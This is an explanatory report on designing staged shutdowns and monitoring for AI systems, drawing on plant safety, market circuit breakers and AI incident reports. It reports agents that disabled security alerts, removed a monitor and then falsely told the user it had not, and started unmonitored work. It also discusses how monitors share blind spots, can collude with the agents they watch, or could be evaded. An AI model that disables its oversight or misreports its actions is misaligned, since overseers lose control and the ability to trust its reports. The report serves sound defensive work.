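There is also no general way to resume a blocked conversation, even though, according to the guide, a flag doesn't prove that the agent did anything wrong. The customer may have to start the task again after a false alarm. This pause is therefore more disruptive than you'd expect from its place near the top of the table, particularly if the agent has been working for hours.

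### Handing a robot over to a stronger controller

Researchers can test a handover on simulated robots, which can fail thousands of times without hurting anyone. In *AEGIS*, Chen (2026) tested a system where a small AI model controls a robot arm and a model about nine times as large takes over when the small one seems about to fail.

The warning comes from a probe, a small program that reads the small model's internal activity at each step. Chen trained it on the early part of past attempts to predict whether each would fail. Given one failed attempt and one successful one, the probe scored the failed one higher about 76% of the time.

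Chen set the alarm level using steps from successful attempts, aiming for a false trigger on 10% of them. The system ignores triggers in the first fifth of an attempt, then allows at most one for every 20 steps on average. A trigger hands control to the large model at the end of the current group of ten actions, so the robot doesn't stop partway through a planned movement. The large model keeps control for at least three groups and gives it back only after the score has stayed below a level lower than the alarm level. The small model keeps running in the background to supply the score, which would be lost in an ordinary suspension.

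The experiment used ten tasks with 70 random starts each. Every controller faced the same 700 situations, and the small model on its own failed in 646 of them. Chen fixed the main comparisons before seeing the results. To test whether the probe's timing mattered, Chen compared AEGIS with a version that used the large model equally often but ignored the probe, and another that triggered at random.

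| How the system chose when to hand over | Failures turned into successes (of 646) | Successes turned into failures (of 54) |
|---|---|---|
| Using the probe (AEGIS) | 65 (10.1%) | 10 |
| Same amount of help, ignoring the probe | 30 (4.6%) | 17 |
| At random | 33 (5.1%) | 10 |

Using the probe to time the handovers rescued about twice as many attempts. The size of this advantage is less certain, because the simulator sometimes gave different results on different computers. When Chen repeatedly chose among the available results, the typical advantage over each comparison fell by about half but never disappeared.

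Other approaches rescued more failures than AEGIS did. Using the large model throughout turned 31.9% of the failures into successes. Going back to an earlier point and trying again rescued 15.5%, although the paper describes this method inconsistently, in one place as rerunning the small model and in another as running a strong one. AEGIS's advantage is that it needs the large model for only 38% of steps. That share is still much higher than one might expect from the limit on triggers, because each handover lasts for many steps. Similarly, an AI company that limits the number of shutdowns but not their length could find its system shut down for much more of the time than it expected.

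We can learn little about preventing catastrophes from these results, mostly because the robot failed so often. AEGIS spoiled 18.5% of the attempts that would have succeeded, but this hardly mattered because there were only 54 of them. Suppose instead that one attempt in 1,000 were going to fail, and that AEGIS rescued and spoiled attempts at the same rates as before. Out of 100,000 attempts, 100 would be going to fail. AEGIS would rescue about ten of those and spoil about 18,500 attempts that would have succeeded.

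Missing nine failures out of ten is acceptable when a robot might drop a bowl, but not when an attack could cost $1 billion. Chen also had hundreds of failures to learn from, and the robot wasn't trying to hide them. Limiting the number of triggers would be dangerous in a fallback shutdown, because the shutdown system might ignore a real alarm after several false ones. If an AI system is dangerous because it is very capable, a more capable one could be a worse backup, and a simpler program or a person would often be safer.

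The testing method does carry over. Chen cites a study of language models in which a predictor scored a high 0.94 on the same ranking measure, but the interventions it triggered lowered the success rate by 26 percentage points. A company testing its own staged responses should therefore measure how much harmless work they disrupt and compare them with responses triggered at random times.

### Stock-market circuit breakers

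Stock exchanges have used staged stops in real crises for decades. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6%, and American exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts, called circuit breakers, the following year. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%, though neither halt applies late in the day. If the index falls 20%, the market closes until the next day.

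The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The market never reached the 13% level, although it closed down 12% on one of those days.

China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days in January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5% soon after lunch. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% within a few minutes. On 7 January the market closed before 10 a.m., after less than 15 minutes of trading, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening.

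The Chinese regulator said that the rule had produced a magnet effect, in which investors hurry to sell before a halt and so make the halt more likely. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's 1994 model showed how this could happen: someone who had planned to sell tomorrow has a reason to sell now if the market may soon close. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen and colleagues, reaches a similar result in a more detailed model, where prices also become more volatile as they near the threshold.

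Evidence of a magnet effect in real markets is mixed. Wong, Kong and Li (2020) found signs of one in Chinese trading data. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) studied daily price limits on Taiwanese shares and found that prices sped up towards the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this for the lower limit. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no such effect in Spain, where reaching a limit triggers a short auction. A group of American exchanges and trading firms reviewed the March 2020 halts and concluded that they had worked as intended, though its members were partly judging their own rules.

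A magnet effect is hard to separate from ordinary bad news, because whatever pushes a market down 5% may well push it down 7%. In January 2016 investors were also worried about China's currency and the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. But the rule gave them good reason to sell quickly, because the second threshold was only two percentage points beyond the first and reaching it closed the market for the day. The first two American thresholds are six points apart, and reaching the second halts trading for only another 15 minutes.

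Customers who hear that an AI service may soon stop might similarly rush to finish large jobs, and managers might hurry a training run to completion. An operator can reduce the temptation by leaving a wide gap between stages and making the early ones short. The comparison is limited because everyone can see how far an index has fallen, whereas the probability that an AI system is dangerous is an uncertain estimate that the operator can keep private.

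### When the last stage isn't enough

Cutting the power works only if the operator knows which computers to turn off. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider it fairly straightforward to shut down an AI system that runs only in data centres. If copies have spread to personal computers, they think finding them all might be impossible. Their list of research subjects includes shutting down parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses and using cyberweapons, but they don't claim that any of these would work.

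Causing a blackout to stop an AI system could itself do enormous harm. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated in *Lights Out* that the August 2003 blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City, where power was back within about a day. A blackout meant to stop an AI system might have to last much longer, and it would not erase copies of the system stored on disk. It could also cut off the communications that people responding to the emergency need.

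It is therefore much better to keep the activity from spreading. Barnett and colleagues suggest identity checks at cloud providers, financial services and online job platforms, so that a system acting on its own would struggle to rent computers or hire people. They also want circuit breakers in power grids, markets and supply chains, which could limit the damage even if nobody had identified which system was responsible.

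Even if the system hasn't copied itself, other organisations' software may already be acting on what it produced. An operator can prepare by listing those outside systems and agreeing with their owners on how to stop them.

Where essential services depend on the system, a backup that doesn't fail for the same reason can make a shutdown tolerable. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that running more copies of the same AI system can make that system harder to stop.

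An abrupt stop can leave a customer's network open to attackers, for example if an agent has deleted the old firewall rules but not yet written the new ones. The operator could give each agent a minute to finish or reverse what it is doing. In the running example, with a 50% probability of danger and a 1% chance each minute that the loss becomes unavoidable, that minute would cost $5 million on average. It is worth allowing only if it would prevent at least that much harm from an abrupt stop, and only for agents that still obey instructions. The company can largely avoid this choice by having its agents write the new firewall rules before they delete the old ones.

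## Combining detectors and keeping the backup independent

Every stage of a response needs a detector to trigger it, and the fallback shutdown has to work after the smaller steps have failed. An operator can make the detectors and the fallback shutdown more reliable by adding spares. How much a spare helps depends on how the operator combines it with the original and whether one fault can disable both.

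### Voting rules in process plants

A plant with several pressure sensors needs a rule for how many of them must report high pressure before the plant shuts down. Engineers call this a voting rule. Under one out of two (1oo2), either of two sensors can shut down the plant. Under two out of two (2oo2), both must report high pressure, and under two out of three (2oo3), any two must. A system with a single sensor is called 1oo1.

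Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS*, an engineering guide, describes a pressure switch that shuts a plant down by cutting an electric current. If a wire breaks, the current stops and the plant shuts down unnecessarily. If the switch's contacts weld together, the current keeps flowing however high the pressure gets, and nobody notices until a test or an emergency. A second switch can protect against one fault or the other, depending on the voting rule.

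Ye gives simplified formulas for both kinds of failure. Let u be the rate at which a sensor develops hidden faults that would prevent a trip, and T the time between tests. Let s be the rate of faults that cause a false trip, and R the average time to repair one. The table shows the formulas for identical sensors that fail independently, with the values from Kenexis's example.

| Voting rule | Chance of failing when needed | Kenexis' example | False-trip rate | Kenexis' example |
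|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | uT/2 | 3.3% | s | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1oo2 | (uT)²/3 | 0.14% | 2s | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2oo2 | uT | 6.6% | 2s²R | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2oo3 | (uT)² | 0.43% | 6s²R | 8.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

A hidden fault lasts until the next test, on average half the test interval T, so a single sensor is out of action for a fraction uT/2 of the time. Under 1oo2, the plant is unprotected only while both sensors have hidden faults, so the chance depends on the square of uT. Under 2oo2, a fault in either sensor prevents the trip, which doubles the risk compared with a single sensor. But a false trip requires the second sensor to fail during the R hours staff spend repairing the first.

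Three sensors form three pairs, so the 2oo3 rule misses real danger three times as often as 1oo2 and causes three times as many false trips as 2oo2. It is still much better than a single sensor in both respects.

Kenexis doesn't state the unit of its false-trip rates, but they fit the formulas if they are per hour and a repair takes 72 hours. A single sensor would then cause a false trip about every 25 years, and two sensors under 1oo2 about every 13 years. Under 2oo3 the average gap would be 13,000 years. No real plant would achieve that, because some faults affect several sensors at once and the calculation leaves them out.

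Kenexis recommends a single sensor wherever it is good enough, since it is the cheapest and the easiest to maintain. A plant that needs more protection can use 1oo2 if it can tolerate the extra false trips. The 2oo2 rule suits only functions with modest safety requirements. Plants that need strong protection and few false trips often pay for 2oo3.

### Voting among AI detectors

An AI detector can misjudge a session even when it is working normally, so its operator needs to know how often it misses dangerous sessions and how often it flags harmless ones. Suppose a company monitors a million sessions, of which 100 are dangerous. Each of its detectors catches 90% of dangerous sessions, raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones, and makes mistakes independently of the others.

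| The company stops a session when | Dangerous sessions caught | Harmless sessions stopped | Missed trips | False trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its only detector raises an alarm | 90% | 1% | 10 | 10,000 |
| Either of two does | 99% | 1.99% | 1 | 19,900 |
| Both of two do | 81% | 0.01% | 19 | 100 |
| Two of three do | 97.2% | about 0.03% | 2.8 | 300 |

All three detectors catch 72.9% of dangers (0.9³), and exactly two catch another 24.3% (3 × 0.9² × 0.1), which adds up to the 97.2%.

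The best rule depends on how many false trips the company would accept to avoid one missed trip. Moving from both-of-two to two-of-three catches about 16 more dangerous sessions and stops about 200 more harmless ones, or 12 for each extra dangerous session caught. Moving from two-of-three to either-of-two catches only 1.8 more dangerous sessions and stops 19,600 more harmless ones, or about 10,900 for each extra dangerous session caught.

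| Cost of a missed trip, in false trips | Best rule |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.2 | Don't stop sessions |
| 1.2 to 12 | Both of two |
| 12 to 10,900 | Two of three |
| More than 10,900 | Either of two |

A company with only two detectors should switch from requiring both to accepting either at about 1,100.

In the running example, an attack does $1 billion of damage, which is 20,000 times the cost of suspending one customer's agents and 200 times the cost of shutting down the whole service. If one session in 10,000 were dangerous, either-of-two would suit the suspension and two-of-three the shutdown. But in the example only one in 10 million is, which makes every limit in the table about 1,000 times higher. Two-of-three then suits the suspension, and detectors this weak could never justify an automatic shutdown of the whole service.

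Some arrangements work like a both-of-two vote without being called one. OpenAI's monitoring has four layers, according to NDTV Profit. Probes that need little compute screen the model's internal activity, an AI reviewer examines what they flag, and further layers investigate what the reviewer flags. If the probes miss a danger, the later layers usually don't examine it, just as one detector that doesn't fire prevents a trip under both-of-two.

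OpenAI therefore sets the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms. Suppose the probes catch 99% of dangerous activity and wrongly flag 10% of harmless activity, while the reviewer catches 90% and wrongly flags 1%. If their errors are independent, both flag 89% of dangerous activity and 0.1% of harmless activity. If the probes were as strict as the reviewer and also caught 90%, both would flag only 81% of dangerous activity.

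OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. If the reviewer found two dangerous cases in that sample, the probes would probably have missed about 40 in all. The sample can't reveal dangerous cases that the reviewer also misses. For its most advanced training runs and its internal coding agents, OpenAI skips the probes and sends everything to the reviewer.

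### Why detectors fail together

A flood, a bad batch of parts or a technician's mistake can disable every sensor in a group. Engineers often allow for such common-cause failures with a beta factor, written β, which is the share of one device's failures that affect all the devices at once. In Ye's version, the chance that a 1oo2 pair fails when needed becomes

((1 − β)uT)²/3 + βuT/2.

The first term is the chance that both sensors fail separately, and the second is the chance that one cause disables both. With β at 10%, Kenexis' example changes like this:

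| Voting rule | Fails when needed, independent faults | Fails when needed, β = 10% | Years between false trips, independent faults | Years between false trips, β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 25 | 25 |
| 1oo2 | 0.14% | 0.45% | 13 | 13 |
| 2oo2 | 6.6% | 6.6% | 39,000 | 250 |
| 2oo3 | 0.43% | 0.68% | 13,000 | 250 |

Adding more sensors of the same kind doesn't reduce the second term. If a tenth of failures affect every sensor, the chance of failure with even 100 sensors is at least a tenth of the chance with one. Shared failures have a larger effect on false trips. Ye notes that when at least two sensors must agree, separate failures coincide so rarely that the false-trip rate is roughly βs.

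In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand use separate beta factors for missed and false trips because the causes can differ. For example, a jammed mechanism can stop several valves from closing, but it won't make them close by mistake. They also describe false trips in which no sensor is broken. A fire detector may react to reflected sunlight or to a welder's flame. Adding detectors of the same kind won't help, because the sunlight or the flame would set them all off. Similarly, an AI monitor may react to an employee who is imitating an attack to test it, so the company needs a way to tell staff that the test is planned.

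Shared mistakes weaken AI detectors in the same way. Suppose half of each detector's misses are dangers that none of the detectors can recognise, and half of its false alarms come from harmless sessions that they all flag.

| Rule | Caught, independent mistakes | Caught, half the mistakes shared | False alarms, independent mistakes | False alarms, half the mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 99% | 94.7% | 1.99% | 1.5% |
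| Both of two | 81% | 85.3% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 94.2% | 0.03% | 0.51% |

The figures all move towards those of a single detector. A company that chose either-of-two to avoid missed trips now has five times as many missed trips, and one that chose both-of-two to avoid false trips has 50 times as many false trips.

In the running example, two alarms raised the probability of danger to 8.3%, assuming the detectors make mistakes independently. If just 1% of the first detector's false alarms come from sessions that also fool the second, the probability after two alarms is only about 0.8%, and a full shutdown is no longer justified.

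### Why a second AI monitor may add little

Running one monitor repeatedly is the easiest way to get several votes, but the monitor can make the same mistake each time. In Anthropic's ten trials with 40 simulated attacks, which Axios reported, the monitoring missed 20 attacks every time, caught eight every time, and caught the other 12 only some of the time. The average catch rate per trial was therefore between 23% and 47%. If all the attacks had been equally hard to detect, even the lowest of those rates would have left only about three uncaught after ten independent trials, rather than 20. The misses were mostly due to something about those attacks that the monitor couldn't detect, so an eleventh trial would probably have missed most of them too.

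The attacks were designed for the test, so the result doesn't measure the share of real dangers the monitor would miss. But it is a good reason to add a monitor that examines different evidence. Anthropic's risk report on the model, Claude Opus 4.6, lists several kinds of monitoring, including automatic review of how its coding agent is used, checks on proposed code changes, and security monitoring. Using them together should catch more than running any one of them ten times.

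A monitor built on another company's model may help less than it seems to if it reads the same record as the other monitors. OpenAI points out that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat in its reasoning. If it leaves this out, every monitor that relies on the written reasoning loses the same clue. Similar training could also lead two models to flag the same behavior as suspicious. Carlucci and colleagues also mention the risk that a monitor might collude with the agent it watches because both are similar advanced AI models.

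If a feed leaves out some sessions, every monitor that uses it will miss them. Carlucci and colleagues cite coverage of about 99.9% for OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents. In a company with 10 million sessions a year, the remaining 0.1% would be 10,000 sessions, and even ten monitors on that feed would miss them all. The break-in at Hugging Face began in internal tests where OpenAI says its monitors for this kind of misbehaviour weren't running.

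Ordinary office life can also make safeguards fail together. Carlucci and colleagues describe how this could happen at a company that uses AI agents to write its own software:

- The same policies set what agents may do, how strictly people review their work and when monitors raise alarms. Under pressure to work faster, the company may gradually loosen all of these.
- When the company upgrades the agent's model, every monitor that staff adjusted to the old model may become less accurate on the same day.
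- Agents write more and more of the code and tests that the company later uses to judge what is normal, so their mistakes can become part of the standard.
- A human reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before its code may look only for what the explanation leads them to expect.

Carlucci and colleagues haven't confirmed that any company has these problems. They also assumed that the agents weren't trying to evade the safeguards. An agent that was trying to evade them would have reason to look for the weakness all the monitors share.

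### What makes a fallback independent

A fallback shutdown is useful only if it still works after whatever caused the primary response to fail. In the running example, the suspension fails in 10% of real dangers and the shutdown in 1%. If the failures are independent, both fail in one danger out of 1,000. But suppose that in one danger out of 100, the agent has taken over the administrator account that controls both. They would then fail together at least ten times as often, however reliable each had been in separate tests.

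The fallback therefore needs its own source of information. If the primary response depends on a monitor that reads the agent's conversation, the fallback could use network traffic, computing use or the creation of new accounts. OpenAI compares conversations with network logs, but only for sensitive work and in the last of its four layers. A fallback should be able to raise an alarm over unusual network traffic even if no review of the conversation has found anything wrong.

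The fallback also needs credentials that no agent can use. Carlucci and colleagues note that internal coding agents can inspect the code of their own safeguards and may be able to try to change it. An agent's ordinary work might require permission to edit a monitor, but the agent has no such reason to edit the shutdown switch. The company can keep the switch in a separate system where only a few people have accounts.

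Different people should maintain the two systems, so one person's misunderstanding doesn't affect both. At Buncefield, where a missing padlock disabled the backup switch, a second technician who knew what the padlock was for might have noticed it was missing. But having a second team can make both teams less careful if each assumes the other is checking. Carlucci and colleagues also want the people in charge to have access to raw data, so they don't depend entirely on an automated summary.

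Finally, the fallback has to stop the system by another route. Carlucci and colleagues require that the company never let its setup depend on an AI system in a way that prevents a safe shutdown. If that happens anyway, the company must restore its ability to shut the system down before the system continues any work that affects safety. If the blocked shutdown has already led to losses, the company must stop or isolate the system by other means, such as terminating it at the infrastructure level, cutting its network connection or revoking its credentials. The table matches these means to some of the ways Carlucci and colleagues say an ordinary stop can fail.

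| Why the ordinary stop fails | What could work instead |
|---|---|
| The program has to cooperate in closing itself, and doesn't respond | Terminate it from the machine that hosts it |
| The agent has started other programs, which keep running | Shut down or isolate every machine they run on |
| The job has moved to a machine that staff don't know about | Revoke its credentials at the services it uses |
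| The agent still holds an old credential after staff have changed its permissions | Cut its network connection |

None of these methods covers every case. Revoking credentials does nothing to a program that no longer needs them, and cutting the network connection leaves the program running. An operator should have at least two methods ready that don't depend on the same administrator account or control server.

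Staff also have to test the fallback, because a fault can go unnoticed in a switch that nobody uses. In Kenexis' example, testing four times as often would cut a single device's chance of failure from 3.3% to 0.8%. For a pair in which either device can trigger the shutdown (1oo2), with 10% of failures arising from a shared cause (β), the chance would fall from 0.45% to about 0.09%. The tests should include stopping a harmless job while the ordinary controls are switched off, because the fallback may otherwise pass only by relying on those controls.

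### Two agents that weakened their monitoring

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to detect misbehaviour during internal coding tasks. On 3 October, an agent using GPT-6.1 Sol turned off alerts to the security team. Three days later, an agent using GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor and then wrongly told the user that it hadn't. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes the company as saying that both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, but "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them."

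*OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that neither run stopped automatically. OpenAI gave neither incident its highest severity rating, the only one that pages its security team immediately, so the 30-minute rule wouldn't have forced a pause.

The lower rating is defensible, since both agents were doing ordinary engineering work and neither was attacking anything. But staff need monitoring to judge how serious an incident is, and if an agent has switched some of it off, the lack of further alarms is weak evidence that the agent is harmless. Disabling a monitor should therefore trigger at least a pause of that session, whatever the agent's apparent reason.

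OpenAI doesn't yet know why the agents did this. It is testing whether they followed their instructions too rigidly or tend to evade monitoring. The answer matters less for the company's immediate response than for the repair, because a monitor that has been removed can't detect anything, whatever the agent's reason for removing it. Clearer instructions might prevent a mistake, but an agent trying to avoid monitoring could look for another way to do it.

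OpenAI also found several cases in which monitored agents had started other work that wasn't monitored. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reports that tests were more exposed to this problem because OpenAI doesn't require monitoring for tests that use certain models. A company could close much of this gap by monitoring any job an agent starts at least as closely as the agent itself.

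The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy told Al Jazeera that monitoring is unreliable if the agent being watched can disable it, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI already had a better arrangement for its coding agent, Codex, whose monitoring runs in the service that handles requests to the model, outside the agent's direct control. OpenAI has also updated the automatic reviewer of Codex's actions to block attempts to disable monitoring. That helps, but the reviewer is another AI system that can make mistakes, so this safeguard is less dependable than giving the agent no access to the monitor.

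### Stopping when monitoring is missing

OpenAI plans to require a safety case for each category of work. A safety case is a documented argument that the work is safe enough, and in this plan it also sets out the monitoring the work needs. Software would automatically stop any work that had no valid safety case or didn't meet the safety case's requirements. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has given no timetable.

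The plan works like the pressure switch that shuts a plant down when its wire breaks. Under the rule, an agent that disables its monitor has its task ended, so it can't keep working unobserved. If the agents in October were simply trying to finish their work, the rule might have given them a reason to leave the monitoring alone, though nobody has shown that they would respond this way.

The drawback is that monitoring also breaks for ordinary reasons. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal sessions over five months. If there were 30 million, spread evenly, about 8,300 started every hour. Roughly 1,000 sessions set off moderate-severity alerts in the whole five months, so stopping every session that began during a one-hour fault would interrupt about eight times that number. This could happen regularly, since a service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month.

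For most companies, a short monitoring fault wouldn't justify a full shutdown. In the running example, responding to alarms prevents an expected loss of $855 million a year, or about $98,000 an hour, while a full shutdown costs $5 million. Even if a longer shutdown cost no more than a short one, monitoring would have to be out for about 51 hours to justify shutting down. This assumes that danger is no more likely during the fault than at other times, which would be wrong if an agent had caused the fault or was waiting for one.

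A monitor that stops working for a single session is more suspicious. Suppose a dangerous agent disables its monitor one time in five, and accidents disable it in one harmless session in 100,000. Losing the monitor then raises the probability of danger from one in 10 million to about 0.2%. That is well above the 0.0056% needed to suspend the customer's agents, but too low for a full shutdown. If accidents affected one session in 1,000, the probability would be only 0.002%, which wouldn't justify even a suspension. Losing a monitor is therefore stronger evidence of danger when the company's monitoring is reliable, and the company will also stop fewer harmless sessions.

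An operator can reduce false trips further by basing its response on when and why monitoring is missing. It can check for a valid safety case before a job starts, when a refusal delays the work but leaves nothing half-finished. If monitoring fails during a job, the operator can let routine actions continue for a few minutes and hold back any that could do serious harm. If monitoring hasn't returned by then, it should pause the job. An agent that has disabled its own monitor should get no grace period, because it could misuse those minutes.

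Spare detectors also reduce the need to stop when one breaks. If one of three fails under the two-of-three rule, the operator can count it as a vote to stop, so an alarm from either of the other two is enough. With the earlier figures, this catches 99% of dangers and stops 1.99% of harmless sessions. If the operator counts the broken detector as a vote to continue, both of the others must agree, which catches only 81%. Either way, the fault alone doesn't cause a stop. But if all three detectors depend on one feed and it fails, the operator has no working detector left.

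An automated check that a monitor is running doesn't show that its alerts will reach anyone. In the incident of 3 October, the monitor kept writing records after the agent had turned off the alerts, so a check that looked only for new records would have found nothing wrong. The operator should send a harmless test case through the whole chain at irregular times and confirm that an alert reaches the person on duty. If it doesn't, the operator should treat the monitoring as lost.

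## Deciding who may stop the system and who must

An alert does little good if the person who receives it isn't sure they are allowed to act. The operator therefore has to decide in advance who may stop the system, who must stop it, who can cancel a stop and who can approve a restart.

### Four kinds of authority

At the company that sells AI agents to work in its customers' networks, an engineer with permission to stop an agent can suspend it without asking anyone first. If she has a duty to stop it, she is answerable for not doing so. Someone with the power to overrule her can cancel her decision, and someone with the power to approve a restart can put the agent back to work.

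An engineer who is allowed to stop the system but not required to may leave the decision to a colleague. If the engineer is required to stop it but has no working switch, they can only take the blame. Perez notes that legal scholars call a person in this position a "liability sponge".

American refineries show how the law can divide this authority. Federal rules assign emergency shutdowns to "qualified operators". Other workers may refuse a task if they reasonably believe it could kill or seriously injure them, but refusing stops only their own work. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California went further. Any refinery employee in the state may now recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

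Refineries have good reason to let only an expert order a shutdown, since an abrupt stop can itself release dangerous material. Suspending one AI agent is usually less dangerous, so the company can let more people do it.

Permission to stop a system is worth little if a manager with a sales target can cancel the stop a minute later. The stop should remain in force during any review, and the reviewer should not be responsible for the revenue at stake. The same separation helps with restarts, because managers can easily pressure the engineer who stopped the agent if only she can approve its return.

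Courts can also overrule a decision to stop. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A district court blocked the order, partly because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then replaced the order with another that had the same effect, and an appeals court held that this was not contempt of court. An AI company or regulator that stops a whole class of systems after one failure should expect the same objection and record why it thinks the others share the fault.

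### Who should hold the power to stop

Nobody has measured how well different groups make this decision for AI systems. The table gives reasonable expectations.

| Who decides | Speed | Knowledge | Incentive | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any employee | Seconds, with a switch to hand | May see the problem first, but may not know about a planned test | Fear of blame | A false trip, or leaving it to someone else |
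| On-call team | Minutes | Can read the alerts and records | Answerable for both kinds of error | Dismissing a real alert when tired or rushed |
| Senior management | Minutes to hours | Knows what a shutdown would cost, but relies on staff for the technical facts | Revenue and reputation | A missed trip |
| Outside evaluator | Minutes to days, depending on access | Expert, but may see only what the company shares | Loses no sales, but may need the company's goodwill | A missed trip for lack of evidence |
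| Government | Hours to weeks | Has intelligence and other companies' reports, but little operating data | Public safety and politics | A stop that is late or too broad |

A government with clear authority can act within days, as several did after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX on 10 March 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day, the European regulator on 12 March and the American regulator on 13 March, all before anyone had established the cause. That would still be too slow for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where the agents that broke in went from taking confidential data to sharing the company's credentials in 26 minutes. A government is better placed to stop a product that stays dangerous for days, or to overrule a company that refuses to act.

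Outside evaluators may soon have a larger role. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed embedding them in AI companies, and OpenAI committed to the arrangement. Perez points out, however, that the proposal concerns the pace of development and doesn't settle when to stop a system that is already running.

More people should be allowed to make small stops than large ones. Suppose 1,000 employees can each stop the system, and each does so by mistake once every 100 years. The company should then expect ten mistaken stops a year, which would cost $500,000 in total if each suspended a single customer's agents, or $50 million if each shut down the whole service. The company could let all 1,000 employees suspend an agent, and let any member of the on-call team shut down the service on a colleague's recommendation.

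The company could instead require two people to agree to a full shutdown. Like the two-out-of-two voting rule, this causes fewer false shutdowns but misses more necessary ones. If each person is unreachable 5% of the time, the company can't fully shut down the system almost 10% of the time. A two-person rule suits restarts better, because restarting late is usually less dangerous than restarting too soon.

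The system needs a way to check that a command comes from whoever has the authority to give it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's. The check should run outside the agent so that the agent cannot obey an impostor or reject a genuine command.

### Why people hesitate

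People who are allowed to stop a system might still not do it. In the escalator death mentioned earlier, at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston, no rider needed permission to press the stop button. The man fell shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026. Two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on, and others passed on the stairs alongside. The first call for help came after about 20 minutes, and a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21.

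Perez doesn't claim to know what the riders were thinking. Some may not have noticed the button, or may have thought only staff could use it. Others may have assumed someone else would act. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané tested that last explanation in 1968. Participants heard, over an intercom, what seemed to be another person having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else was listening, 85% reported the seizure while it was going on, compared with 31% of those who believed four others could also hear it.

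A group can still be fairly safe if its members decide independently. If five people each have a 31% chance of acting, the chance that at least one does is 84%, almost the same as when one person is alone. But people watch each other, and a calm colleague can make an alarm look harmless. Perez cites research on security-camera footage that found at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts, so the inaction at Davis station was unusual. An AI company can avoid relying on such odds by naming one person who must act on each alert and a second who takes over if the first doesn't answer.

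People with a clear duty to stop may still fail to do it. Pilots must abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites, they do so only about 3% of the time, even though they have the training, controls and authority. An engineer watching an agent near the end of a valuable training run could be in a similar position, because carrying on usually works and stopping creates immediate trouble.

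Commercial pressure can discourage a shutdown because the people who must interrupt the system are often the ones who benefit from keeping it running. Even if no manager tells them to keep it running, staff know which customers will complain. Uncertainty about authority also delays shutdowns. An engineer who thinks she needs a director's approval may spend ten minutes finding the director, so the company should state in writing that she doesn't need it.

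After the death, Boston's transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The campaign or the publicity about the death may have helped, but one case isn't enough to separate their effects.

### Protecting people who stop in good faith

The earlier formula, C/(C + L), can also account for fear of blame if we put blame in place of money. Suppose an engineer expects 20 units of blame for missing a real danger and 10 for a false shutdown. She will shut the system down only if the probability of danger is above 33%. After two independent alarms the probability is 8.3%, so she waits. Her company would want her to act at anything above 5.5% if it can't count on noticing a failed suspension in time.

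If the company protects her so that she loses only one unit from a false shutdown, her threshold drops to about 4.8%, close to the company's own, because the protection brings her risks in line with everyone else's.

The objection to this protection is that someone who faces no consequences for a false trip has a reason to stop the system on any suspicion, however weak. Railways have long dealt with misused alarms. One British operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Washington's transit authority once left its escalator stop buttons unpublicised because it feared pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

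London's railway byelaws punish anyone who activates an emergency system "without reasonable cause", so an honest mistake isn't an offence. An AI company could adopt the same test and protect anyone who had reasonable cause to stop a system, given what they could see at the time. It should ask for a short written explanation after the stop, never before it. Having to write one discourages engineers from stopping a system on a whim, without making them afraid to stop it. Someone who keeps stopping systems for no good reason can lose permission to do so. The company should also review decisions not to stop, or staff will learn that doing nothing is safer for them.

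Train designers found another way to limit the harm from careless stops. On current British carriages, a passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. Passengers may then think nobody has heard them. At Holland Park station on the London Underground in 2013, passengers in a smoky train pulled the alarm and saw no response, and about 13 people climbed out onto the track. If employees may only recommend a full shutdown, the company should acknowledge each recommendation at once and tell them what it has decided.

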